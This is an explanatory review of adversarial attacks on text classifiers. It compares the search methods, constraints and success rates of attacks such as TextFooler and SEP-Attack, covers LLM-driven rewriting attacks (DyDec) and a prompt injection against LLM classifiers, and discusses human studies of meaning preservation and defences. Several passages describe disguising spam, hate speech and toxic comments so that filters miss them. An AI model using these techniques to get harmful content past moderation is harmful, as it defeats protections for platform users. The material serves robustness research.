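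A word that fits the context can still change the meaning. In "the acting is ___", BERT may well propose "good", "superb" or "terrible". These attacks therefore rely more heavily on the sentence check than TextFooler does. In TextAttack's versions, BAE requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 between windows of the old and new texts, while BERT-Attack requires only 0.2 between the whole texts and allows changes to up to 40% of the words. Both take around 50 candidates per word and replace words greedily in order of importance, so a large part of any gap between their success rates could come from the thresholds.

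A generative language model can rewrite a whole sentence. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) mentions a 2018 attack that used a paraphrasing network to do this, and an LLM can do the same when prompted for paraphrases. In TextAttack's terms, only the transformation changes. The goal function still tests each paraphrase on the target model, and the search still selects which to keep or rewrite again. But rules about parts of speech or the share of words changed make little sense when the whole sentence is new, so the attack has to rely almost entirely on the check on meaning.

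### Searching with a population

TextFooler, PWWS and similar attacks are greedy: they choose one replacement at a time and never revise it. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, object that this rules out some solutions, because the best replacement for one word can depend on what happens to the others. In the example, "drab" was the best replacement for "dull" while "wooden" was still in place, but another word might have been better once "stiff" had replaced "wooden".

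Population-based attacks avoid this by developing many altered texts at once. TextAttack's version of the genetic attack that Alzantot and colleagues introduced in 2018 keeps 60 texts. In each of up to 20 rounds, it alters every text a little and then combines pairs of texts, favouring those that have lowered the correct label's score the most. To combine two texts, it takes the word at each position from one of the two at random. For example, a text with "drab" and "wooden" and a text with "dull" and "stiff" can produce one with "drab" and "stiff". The attack may change at most 20% of the words, and a language model removes replacements that fit the context badly.

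Particle-swarm search, which Zang and colleagues applied to text in 2020, treats each altered text as a particle moving through the space of possible replacements. Each particle tends to move towards the best texts found so far. The replacement words come from HowNet, a database that labels words with sememes, or basic units of meaning. One word can replace another if they share a sememe and a part of speech.

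These searches cover more combinations but take much longer. Morris and colleagues found that some took over four days on 1,000 long film reviews, so they tested only 100 reviews from that dataset.

### Gradients

Instead of querying the model with each candidate, HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible swap from the gradient g of the model's error at the position of the word:

change in error ≈ (new word's vector − old word's vector) · g

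A single gradient calculation gives an estimate for every word in the vocabulary. The original attack mostly changed characters, but TextAttack implements the version that swaps words, with at most two changes per text. This version uses beam search, which keeps the ten most promising texts after each step, whereas greedy search keeps only one.

The estimate assumes that the error changes in a straight line between the two words, so it can be inaccurate when they are far apart. Ren and colleagues tested an attack that used such estimates to choose among WordNet synonyms. It reduced one classifier's accuracy on long film reviews to 37.4%, while trying the synonyms on the model, one word after another in reading order, reduced it to 10.0%. The weaker result reflects the estimate rather than gradient access itself, since an attacker who has the gradients can also query the model to check the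 most promising swaps.

### Attacks without class scores

All the methods above use class scores or gradients to tell whether a change has helped. A hard-label attacker has neither and usually starts from a text that the model already misclassifies, then makes it more like the original.

Guo and colleagues describe the usual starting point, in which the attacker replaces random words with random synonyms until the label flips. In the running example, this might give "The storyline is drab and the performance is stilted". The attacker then puts original words back wherever doing so keeps the label wrong, perhaps restoring "plot" and "acting".

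Their own attack, LBA, then improves this text by sampling. It repeatedly picks one of the changed positions at random and proposes another synonym for it. It estimates how promising each proposal is from the quality of the text and from how often changes at that position have appeared in texts that fooled the model. This frequency partly makes up for the missing scores. Quality includes similarity to the original, grammar and fluency, all of which the attacker can calculate without the target model. LBA is more likely to accept promising proposals, but it sometimes accepts a poor one to avoid getting stuck. It queries the target model only after accepting a proposal.

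A hard-label attack starts from a text that already fools the model, which is often easy to find. Whether the attack counts as successful then depends largely on how much change the constraints allow and how many queries remain to reduce the change.

A transfer attacker relies on scores from substitute models instead. Simply reusing one model's adversarial examples against another model doesn't work very well. Jin and colleagues took long film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool one model and gave them to two others, which still classified between 75% and 90% of them correctly.

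SEP-Attack, by Liu and colleagues, looks for changes that are less specific to one model. For each substitute, it calculates the margin between the score of the correct label and the highest score of any other label. It then searches for texts that minimize a weighted sum of these margins. Nobody knows in advance which substitute most resembles the target, so SEP-Attack repeats the search with several deliberately different sets of weights.

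In each search, Liu and colleagues first replace more words than the constraint allows. They then restore original words one at a time, each time choosing the word whose return weakens the attack least. They do this because TextFooler's importance scores can be misleading, since deleting a word also changes the context of the words around it. Finally, they select texts that the substitute models still tend to misclassify after small further changes, because a success that depends on the exact wording is less likely to carry over to another model.

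### The methods compared

The table describes TextAttack's versions of the first nine attacks, and the original papers sometimes use other settings. It leaves out the rules against changing stop words or changing the same word twice.

| Method | Attacker sees | Transformation | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Class scores | Nearby words in an embedding | Word and sentence similarity, part of speech | Greedy, by importance |
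| PWWS | Class scores | WordNet synonyms | None | Greedy, by saliency × fall in score |
| TextBugger | Class scores (gradients in another version) | Character edits, nearby words | Sentence similarity | Greedy, by importance |
| DeepWordBug | Class scores | Character edits | Edit distance | Greedy, by importance |
| BAE | Class scores | Words proposed by BERT | Sentence similarity (strict), part of speech | Greedy, by importance |
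| BERT-Attack | Class scores | Words proposed by BERT | Sentence similarity (loose), 40% of words | Greedy, by importance |
| Genetic attack | Class scores | Nearby words in an embedding | Word similarity, fluency, 20% of words | Population of 60 texts |
| Particle swarm | Class scores | Words sharing a sememe | None | Population of moving particles |
| HotFlip | Gradients | Swaps with the highest estimated error | Word similarity, part of speech, two words | Beam of ten texts |
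| LBA | Predicted label | Synonyms | Query budget, with text quality guiding the search | Random flip, then sampling |
| SEP-Attack | Nothing during the search | Synonyms | Distance from the original | Greedy on substitute models, then restoring words |

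## How much does the success rate vary with the attack, its budget and the model?

The best-known attack methods nearly always succeed against an ordinary classifier when there is no limit on queries. Their success rates vary more when the attacker has a budget, has to meet stricter constraints or faces a different model.

### One classifier, three attacks

Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, and attacked it with TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger to get a baseline for their own more robust model. They used 100 reviews, 90 of which BERT classified correctly before any attack.

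| | TextFooler | PWWS | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 89 of 90 | 87 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| ASR | 98.89% | 96.67% | 90.00% |
| Words changed | 10.0% | 5.9% | 31.3% |
| Average queries | 741 | 1,505 | 583 |
| Total time | 18 minutes | 33 minutes | 25 minutes |

TextFooler and PWWS differ by two reviews, which could easily be chance. TextBugger's eight extra failures are harder to attribute to chance if, as it seems, all three attacks ran on the same reviews. Still, all three attacks lead to the same conclusion about whether this classifier is robust.

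The attacks differ much more in how much computation they need and how much of the text they change. PWWS needed twice as many queries as TextFooler because it tests every synonym of every word before it changes anything, but it altered the fewest words. TextBugger needed the fewest queries but edited almost a third of each review. It generates only five versions of a word, which keeps the number of queries low, but it probably has to edit more words because the best of the five is often not very effective. It also took longer than TextFooler despite making fewer queries, so the number of queries doesn't fully determine how long an attack takes. Checking candidates for similarity also takes time.

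### The query budget

The next table collects results for TextFooler against BERT on IMDB reviews from four papers.

| Source | Query budget | ASR | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 100 | 7.1% | not reported |
| Guo and colleagues | 400 | 40.3% | 3.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | 700 | 66.0% | 4.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | 1,000 | 75.0% | 5.4% |
| Jin and colleagues | none reported | 85.0% | 6.1% |
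| Li and colleagues | none reported | 98.9% | 10.0% |

Published success rates for the same attack on the same type of model and the same dataset therefore range from 7% to 99%. The papers used different copies of BERT, different samples of reviews and perhaps different settings for TextFooler, so only the three rows from Guo and colleagues form a controlled series. There, raising the budget from 400 to 1,000 queries raised the rate by 35 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 268 attacked reviews, which gives each a margin of error of about five or six points, so chance can't account for the rise.

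The rate at 100 queries is so low because TextFooler uses one query per word to rank the words before it replaces any. An IMDB review averages about 215 words, so 100 queries usually run out before the ranking is complete. Shorter texts leave more of the budget for replacements. With the same 100 queries, Liu and colleagues measured success rates of 14.8% on Yelp reviews (about 152 words), 18.8% on news items (43 words) and 47.1% on short film reviews (20 words). The 7.1% is thus mostly due to how TextFooler uses its queries rather than to BERT's robustness.

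The difference between the last two rows needs another explanation, since neither paper reports a limit on queries. Sampling error is too small to explain it, because 89 successes in 90 attacks give a 95% interval from 94% to nearly 100%, well above 85%. Li and colleagues' attacks changed 10.0% of the words, compared with 6.1% in the original TextFooler paper. Looser constraints would produce both the higher success rate and the heavier editing, although a more fragile copy of BERT could have contributed.

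Which of two attacks looks stronger can also depend on the query budget. Guo and colleagues gave TextFooler and TextBugger 100 queries per short film review, and TextBugger succeeded more often, by 58.9% to 51.9%. With 150 queries, TextFooler was ahead by 73.2% to 63.3%. On Yelp reviews, TextBugger led at 200 queries, the two were level at 400, and TextFooler led at 600. This makes sense because TextBugger has only five versions of a word to test, while TextFooler may test up to 50 replacements, which takes more queries but gives it more options when the easy ones fail.

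### Attacks designed for small budgets

SEP-Attack, the transfer attack by Liu and colleagues, searches for candidates on substitute models and sends only the finished ones to the target. With 10 queries per text, it fooled BERT on 99.1% of IMDB reviews, 93.0% of Yelp reviews, 70.2% of short film reviews and 58.8% of news items. TextFooler had a lower success rate on all four datasets with ten times as many queries.

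The two set-ups differ, however. To attack BERT, SEP-Attack used four other classifiers trained for the same task, with accuracies between about 84% and 98%, which it could query without limit. It then submitted up to ten altered versions of each text to BERT, and only one had to succeed. TextFooler had no substitutes, so it did all its searching on the target. An attacker needs plenty of labelled reviews to train substitutes, so one who has only an account with the service could not do the same.

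Two earlier transfer attacks are a fairer comparison, because they also relied on substitute models and had ten tries. They succeeded on 37.4% and 25.9% of the IMDB reviews, so substitute models alone don't explain SEP-Attack's 99.1% success rate.

Small budgets can also hide differences between target models. When Liu and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier adversarially trained on HotFlip's examples, TextFooler's success rate on IMDB was 7.6%, about the same as against the ordinary classifier. SEP-Attack's was 85.4%, 14 percentage points lower than against the ordinary classifier.

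Attacks that use only the predicted label also do surprisingly well with few queries. Guo and colleagues compared five of them, including their own LBA, with TextFooler and TextBugger, which use the class probabilities. The table gives results against BERT at the smallest budget for each dataset.

| | Short film reviews | News items | Yelp reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query budget | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
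| TextFooler | 13.7% | 16.1% | 32.2% | 40.3% |
| TextBugger | 32.6% | 23.9% | 38.4% | 44.8% |
| Hard-label attacks | 90.7% | 78.0% | 97.1% | 87.3% |

Hard-label attacks succeed more often despite having less information because any adversarial example counts as a success, however clumsy. A hard-label attack already has one once it finds its starting text, and it uses the rest of its budget to improve that example. All five attacks used the same starting procedure, which is presumably why Guo and colleagues report a single success rate for all five.

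The five attacks differ in how well they use those remaining queries. On the news items, a genetic attack from 2021 had 39% of the words changed when its 100 queries ran out, while LBA had 14%. TextFooler changed only 6% of the words in its successful attacks, but it succeeded far less often, probably on the easiest texts. LBA has the same success rate as its hard-label rivals, so its advantage over them is the quality of the texts it produces.

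An attacker who can see probabilities can also run a hard-label attack, which ignores them. So if heavily edited texts count as valid, the hard-label success rates are a better guide than TextFooler's to what even this attacker could achieve with 50 or 100 queries.

### Why published rates are hard to compare

An attack's success rate depends on its search method, the candidates it can choose from and the constraints those candidates must meet. If a new attack differs from an old one in all three and has a higher success rate, any of them could explain the improvement. A better search method would be an advance in finding adversarial examples. A longer list of synonyms might be one too, but a looser similarity check may only let through texts that the old attack rightly rejected.

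New attacks often presented their search algorithm as the main contribution, but researchers had no consistent way to compare these algorithms. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) benchmarked black-box search algorithms on sentiment classification and textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). One test gave the algorithms the same search space, meaning the same set of altered texts to choose from, and another gave them the same search budget.

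Two of the 2026 papers show how much such controls matter. Liu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both ran the same four attacks against BERT classifiers with a budget of 100 queries per text. LeapAttack and HQA-Attack are hard-label methods.

| | Short film reviews (Liu) | Short film reviews (Guo) | News items (Liu) | News items (Guo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 47.1% | 51.9% | 18.8% | 16.1% |
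| TextBugger | 45.9% | 58.9% | 27.6% | 23.9% |
| LeapAttack | 63.1% | 93.6% | 30.4% | 78.0% |
| HQA-Attack | 61.4% | 93.6% | 33.0% | 78.0% |

The two papers' success rates for TextFooler differ by no more than five points, which suggests that much of the disagreement in the earlier table came from the budget. For the hard-label attacks, the rates differ by 30 points or more, even though the budget is the same. The most likely reason is that Liu and colleagues count a text as a success only if it is within a distance of 0.15 from the original (apparently the share of words changed), while Guo and colleagues seem to have set no such limit. In Guo and colleagues' test, LeapAttack changed an average of 32% of the words in a news item. If Liu and colleagues applied their limit to every attack, many of the texts that Guo and colleagues counted as successes would have counted as failures.

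Even within one paper, it can be hard to tell which part of an attack is responsible for its success. When Liu and colleagues replaced SEP-Attack's deliberately varied weights with random ones, its success rate on the news items fell only from 58.8% to 57.3%. Omitting only the final selection of candidates reduced the rate to 58.4%. The older transfer attack based on TextFooler had a rate of 12.7%, so most of the gap between the two attacks must come from something other than these two components.

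One likely source of the difference is that SEP-Attack replaces more words than the final limit allows and then restores some. When Liu and colleagues lowered the temporary limit from 0.2 to 0.175, the success rate on news items fell from 58.8% to 50.2%. But the comparison can't rule out that the older attack also had fewer synonyms to choose from or stricter checks on meaning.

TextAttack builds attacks from separate components, which makes it fairly easy to test search methods in isolation. A researcher can keep an existing attack's transformation and constraints, replace only its search method, and give both versions the same number of queries. Any difference in success rate then comes from the search. Two ready-made attacks run with their default settings may differ in other components too, so the one with the higher success rate may have the worse search.

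### Different targets under the same attack

Attacks usually succeed more often against older neural networks than against BERT. With 1,000 queries per IMDB review, TextFooler succeeded in 75.0% of attempts against BERT, 88.6% against an LSTM and 95.3% against a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words. SEP-Attack's success rate on those reviews was at least 98.8% against all three kinds of model, which is too high to rank them by robustness.

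The name of a model doesn't fully identify the target either. The BERT classifier that Liu and colleagues attacked got 96.7% of short film reviews right before the attack, compared with 86.0% for the one in the original TextFooler paper. Classifiers whose accuracies differ this much may well differ in robustness too.

Liu and colleagues also attacked two commercial sentiment analysis services, from Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud, using 100 Yelp reviews. TextBugger, with 100 queries per review, succeeded in 56.5% of attempts against Alibaba's service and 17.5% against Google's. Three other attacks that search by querying the target also did better against Alibaba, by 18 to 30 percentage points. SEP-Attack did better against Google, with a success rate of 75.3% compared with 64.1% against Alibaba. With so few reviews, this reversal could be due to chance. If it is real, Google's service resisted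 attacks that search through queries better than Alibaba's did, but was no better at resisting texts prepared elsewhere.

### Large language models as classifiers

An LLM can classify text without any training on the task. The tests below mostly used LLMs released in 2023 and 2024, and the most recent is dated March 2025. Several generations of models have followed, so the rates may be higher or lower for current models.

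Liu and colleagues used SEP-Attack against Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, and included BERT for comparison.

| | News items | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.8% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 64.4% |

The LLMs had lower attack success rates than BERT on both datasets. On the news items, they were also more accurate than BERT after the attack, although they had been less accurate before it. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 82.4% to about 56%, and BERT's from 93.0% to about 38%.

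But the attack may explain part of the difference. SEP-Attack's substitutes included ALBERT and RoBERTa, two close relatives of BERT, and the attack works best on targets that resemble its substitutes. An LLM not trained on labelled news items resembles the substitutes less, so it could resist texts designed to fool them and still be vulnerable to a search aimed at the LLM itself.

Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by querying the LLMs directly. With 50 queries per short film review, hard-label attacks succeeded in about 90% of attempts against LLaMA 2 and 97% against Vicuna, a chat model, so these two LLMs were no harder to fool than BERT, at 91%. On Yelp reviews, with 200 queries, the rates were about 63% for LLaMA 2 and 75% for Vicuna, well below BERT's 97%.

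A third target had the lowest success rates, about 72% on the short reviews and 51% on Yelp. Guo and colleagues call it GPT-4o but list it as "GPT-4o-mini-tts", the name of a text-to-speech model, so it is unclear which model they attacked. LBA also had to change a larger share of the words to fool this target. On Yelp, it changed about 22%, compared with 13% for LLaMA 2 and 8% for BERT.

### Attacks written by an LLM

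Replacing words one at a time is a poor use of an LLM's ability to write. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, instead had LLMs rewrite whole texts. Their more elaborate attack, Dynamic Deceptor or DyDec, gives LLMs several roles:

1. The target classifies the original text.
2. A second LLM explains why the text received that label.
3. A third turns the explanation into instructions for disguising the text.
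4. A fourth rewrites the text according to those instructions.
5. A fifth scores how similar the new text is to the original, and the target classifies it.

If the label is still correct or the similarity score is too low, the attack starts another round with this feedback, with a limit of eight rounds. One model can fill all the roles. Static Deceptor (StaDec) leaves out the explanation and gives the rewriting model the same instructions for every text instead of tailored ones. With GPT-4o, DyDec cost about 7 cents per text and StaDec 1.5 cents.

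Sultana and colleagues tested both attacks on GPT-4o and on Llama-3-70B, the larger version of Llama 3, using two collections of spam and one each of hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. They attacked only texts from the harmful category, the ones a real attacker would want to disguise. In the first four columns of results, the target model also wrote the attacks. In the last column, GPT-4o ran DyDec against Llama.

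| | GPT-4o, DyDec | GPT-4o, StaDec | Llama, DyDec | Llama, StaDec | Llama, DyDec run by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% | 53.1% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% | 53.0% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.9% |

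For comparison, Sultana and colleagues ran PromptAttack, an earlier method in which an LLM makes typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases the text according to fixed instructions. Its ASR was at most 1.2% on every dataset and against both models. On hate speech, GPT-4o had an ASR of 0% under PromptAttack and 96.8% under DyDec. Testing only with PromptAttack would have made the model look almost perfectly robust.

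They also tested a prompt injection, which inserts an instruction to ignore the task and give a different answer. This succeeded in 38% to 100% of attempts against Llama but in less than 6% against GPT-4o. Sultana and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's training to prioritize the developer's instructions over anything in the user's text. That training offers no obvious protection against DyDec, because DyDec's rewritten texts contain no injected instructions.

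The success rates of DyDec and StaDec depend heavily on the LLM that checks similarity. When GPT-4o replaced Llama as the writer and checker, DyDec's success rate against Llama fell on all five datasets, including from 100% to 61% on fake news. GPT-4o may have been worse at finding what fools Llama, but the check was also stricter, with a minimum similarity score of 7 instead of 6. Sultana and colleagues noticed that Llama gave high scores to StaDec's rewritten spam even when only fragments of the original message remained, and they recommend GPT-4o as the checker.

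They also concede that some rewritten comments were less aggressive than the originals. If a rewritten comment is no longer hateful, a classifier that calls it harmless is correct, and the true success rates are lower than those in the table. The same doubt applies to their transfer test, in which DyDec's successful texts fooled other classifiers in 68% to 100% of cases, because any competent classifier would pass a comment that is no longer insulting.

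Sultana and colleagues expect their attacks to become more effective as LLMs improve, because a better model writes better disguises. But a better model should also be better at seeing through them, and results from GPT-4o and Llama 3 don't show which effect is larger for newer models.

### Does a larger model resist attacks better?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested classifiers fine-tuned from Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes. It attacked them with GCG, which uses gradients to search for a string of tokens to add to the text. On IMDB reviews, the median success rate was almost 100% against a model with 7.6 million parameters and under 20% against one with 12 billion. Larger models were often more robust on other tasks too, but size made no difference on the WordLength task.

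*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) found the opposite tendency with AdvGLUE++, a 2023 collection of adversarial texts generated with TextFooler, TextBugger and a particle-swarm attack. The paper measured how many percentage points of accuracy a model lost when these texts replaced the originals in tests of sentiment, textual entailment and whether two questions mean the same thing.

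| | Sentiment | Question pairs | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, base | 0.1 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, base | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, chat | 22.1 | 34.5 | 17.7 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, chat | 41.6 | 32.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 21.9 | 63.4 | 23.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 26.2 | 63.9 | 33.9 |

The larger model lost more accuracy in eight of the nine comparisons. This conflicts less with the Pythia results than it seems to, because the largest Pythia model had about 1,600 times as many parameters as the smallest, while Asante and colleagues compared models that differed by a factor of two. A trend across the wider range could easily have exceptions between models so close in size.

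The measures also differ, because GCG searches for a weakness in the model under attack, while AdvGLUE++ tests every model on the same ready-made texts, some of which may be easier for one model than another. AdvGLUE++ is also older than Qwen-2.5, so it amounts to a transfer attack on that model.

As with Saxena's definition of the success rate, a model that does poorly on the original texts has less accuracy to lose. This could explain why the smaller base version of LLaMA 2, which was not trained to follow instructions and may have done little better than chance on the original questions, lost only 0.1 points on sentiment. Asante and colleagues report that the chat versions did better on the original texts, which seems the more natural explanation for their larger losses. The paper suggests that the chat versions lost more because they obey adversarial inputs, but a synonym swap contains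 no instruction to obey.

The results for compressed models strengthen this suspicion. When Asante and colleagues compressed Qwen-2.5 7B heavily, its loss on the question pairs shrank from 63.4 points to 2 points or less. They count this as a gain in robustness, but the loss could equally have shrunk because compression damaged the model so badly that it got few of the original questions right. The ASR would help to distinguish between these explanations.

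Another way to compare models of different sizes is by the computation needed to attack them. *Scaling Trends* found that the success rate rose smoothly with the attacker's computation for every model size it tested. Larger Pythia models needed more rounds of attack than smaller ones to reach the same success rate. Qwen-2.5 models needed a similar number of rounds at every size, but each round took more computation on a larger model because the attack has to run the target model. A larger model can therefore take more computation to attack without being harder to fool per query. To account for this, *Scaling Trends* divides the computation used in the attack by the computation used to pretrain the target.

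## Do successful attacks preserve the meaning of the text?

An attack success rate measures robustness only if the recorded successes are errors. A changed answer is not an error if the edit also changed the correct label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example from TextFooler in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. Most readers who could make sense of the new sentence would probably call it unfavourable too.

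### Thresholds based on human ratings

Morris and colleagues asked ten people per example whether the changes in successful TextFooler and genetic attack examples preserved the original meaning. Responses ranged from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and they proposed requiring an average of at least 4. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked how similar the two texts were. Morris and colleagues consider that question too lenient, because people may call two sentences similar when they share most of their words but differ in meaning.

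Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter constraints, as the appendix to *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* describes. People first rated pairs of words on whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. From these ratings, the researchers chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between a word and its replacement, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler's code. They then generated adversarial examples at five thresholds for sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had people rate 100 examples at each. At 0.98, the raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved.

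TFAdjusted is TextFooler's search with these two thresholds and a grammar checker that rejects any altered text with new errors. The table compares the two attacks on BERT and includes versions of TFAdjusted with one constraint removed.

| | Long film reviews | Yelp reviews | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| ASR, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
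| Rating for meaning, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Rating for meaning, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| ASR without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| ASR without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| ASR without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on all three datasets and on two textual entailment datasets. The word threshold accounts for most of the fall. The grammar check made little difference, although half of TextFooler's examples contained more grammatical errors than the originals. Most replacements that break the grammar probably fail the similarity thresholds anyway.

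The same experiments show that TextFooler had seemed stronger than the genetic attack because TextFooler's constraints were looser. When both searches had to satisfy those constraints, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's search 91.1%.

### From single words to whole texts

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) judged four attacks more harshly in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They attacked BERT on 1,000 news items and 1,000 short Yelp reviews. They took 100 substitutions from each attack, showed each one within a few words of context, and asked ten people whether the change preserved the meaning. They counted a substitution as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree") on a scale of 1 to 7.

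An attack usually changes several words, so Hauser and colleagues had to get from single substitutions to whole texts. They counted an attack as valid only if all its substitutions were valid, and estimated the share of valid attacks as

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words and q is the share of valid substitutions. For TextFooler, q is about 0.24. A text with one changed word therefore has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has about 6%, and a text with three has 1.4%.

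| | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, news items | 85.0% | 65.0% | 79.4% | 14.3% |
| ASR, Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 92.2% | 93.5% | 31.5% |
| Valid substitutions | 24% | 13% | 7% | 3% |
| Valid attacks (estimated) | about 4% | just under 4% | under 2% | about 1% |

Hauser and colleagues conclude that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning of the text. BAE did worst even though it has the strictest sentence similarity check of the four attacks, so a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that an attack preserves meaning.

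### What the estimate assumes

The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Suppose every attack changes three words and 24% of all substitutions are valid. The share of texts with only valid substitutions is then 1.4% if the valid ones are scattered at random, but 24% if each text's substitutions are either all valid or all invalid. Some clustering is likely, because some texts contain more words with good synonyms than others.

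Hauser and colleagues acknowledge the dependence but argue that their estimate is, if anything, too high. One reason is that readers probably become less willing to accept a text as more of its words change, even if each change is acceptable on its own. Another is that every attack except PWWS picks its last substitution for sentence similarity, so the earlier ones tend to be worse. But when an attack changes only one word, its only substitution is also its last, so it is probably better than average. One-word attacks probably contribute most of the sum, which suggests that the estimate is too low in this respect. But even if their share of valid substitutions were twice as high, the estimate for TextFooler would rise only from about 4% to at most 8%.

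The definition of a valid attack matters more. Hauser and colleagues require every substitution to preserve the meaning, but the classifier still makes an error if its prediction changes while the correct label stays the same. In the example from Morris and colleagues, replacing "ride" with "motorbike" ruins the meaning but leaves the review just as favourable, whereas replacing "riveting" with "baffling" makes it less favourable.

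In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested whether people still give altered texts the correct label. They showed 378 people original and altered reviews, without saying which were which, and asked whether each was positive or negative. The readers correctly labelled 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the texts altered by nine attacks. They correctly labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's examples, not significantly less than for the originals, but rated how well those examples preserved the meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. They correctly labelled 74.8% of the examples from PWWS, 71.1% of those from BERT-Attack and 55.4% of those from BAE, which is little better than guessing.

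So even if Hauser and colleagues are right about meaning, that doesn't mean BERT was right to change its answer in 96% of cases. On sentiment, most of TextFooler's successes were probably real errors. Jin and colleagues had found much the same in their own check, where people gave the original and altered versions the same label for 92% of short film reviews. In its human evaluation, *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found TextFooler generally the best of the attacks it compared.

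In sentiment classification, however, a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly favourable, so the correct label doesn't show that the meaning was preserved. Other tasks depend more on exact wording. *AdvExpander* (2020) asked people whether pairs of questions meant the same, and found that they gave the correct label to only 71.5% of TextFooler's examples. Changing "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer" is enough to make two equivalent questions differ.

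The readers' 11% disagreement with the labels of the originals shows that the datasets also contain errors and borderline cases. In one short review, a critic complains that missteps send a riveting story "down the path of the mundane". BERT classified the review as positive, apparently in agreement with the dataset. TextFooler then altered the review so that BERT classified it as negative, which counted as a successful attack.

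### Tighter constraints and a defence

Hauser and colleagues also have evidence, independent of their formula, that BERT is more robust than the usual rates imply. When they made TextFooler compare each new version with the original text instead of the previous version, its success rate against ordinary BERT fell to 25.0% on news items and 49.2% on Yelp reviews. Raising the minimum word similarity to 0.8 and sentence similarity to 0.9 reduced it further, to 7.5% and 11.1%. They consider TFAdjusted's word threshold of 0.9 too strict because it excludes many substitutions that people accept.

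They also found that attacks tend to introduce words that BERT has rarely seen. On news items, the words that TextFooler replaced had a median of 736 occurrences in the training data, and the replacements had a median of 18. This suggested a defence in two steps:

1. During training, replace up to 40% of the words in each text, choosing the most important ones and favouring less similar replacements. Train on both the original and the altered text.
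2. When classifying a text, make eight copies, randomly replace 40% of the words other than stop words in each, and add up the classifier's scores.

The training step reduced TextFooler's success rate on news items from 85.0% to 52.4%, and adding the second step reduced it to 3.9%. On Yelp reviews, the rates were 90.5%, 29.8% and 4.4%. The full defence reduced accuracy on unaltered texts by less than one percentage point. The success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack also fell below 5%, but Hauser and colleagues had first restricted both attacks to more similar replacement words, which had already prevented most of their successes.

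The figures below 5% have a serious limitation, because the attacks searched for texts that fooled the classifier without the random copies. Hauser and colleagues then checked how many of those texts still worked with the copies in place. A real attacker would query the complete system and could search for texts that fool it. Hauser and colleagues expect this to remain difficult but did not test it. The defence is also somewhat at odds with their criticism of the attacks, because restoring the classifier's first answer is a mistake if an edit has changed the correct label.

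### Does the text have to look unchanged?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, object to the usual constraints because of what attackers want. Someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and convey the message, and doesn't need to hide the edits. In the paper's example, PWWS changed "toaster" to "wassailer" and "place" to "topographic" in an offensive post, while a real attacker put a space inside the swear word and added "peace peace peace" at the end. The real attacker's version has obviously been tampered with, but readers can still understand it.

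Chen and colleagues built a simple attack, ROCKET, from tricks of this kind. Human annotators rated how well each attack preserved the message of toxic comments. ROCKET scored 1.98 out of 2, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. On a collection of hateful tweets, when the attacks had access only to the predicted labels, ROCKET fooled BERT in 72.4% of attempts, compared with 10.4% for TextFooler. ROCKET was much less effective against spam filters, with a success rate of 1.1% on one collection of emails.

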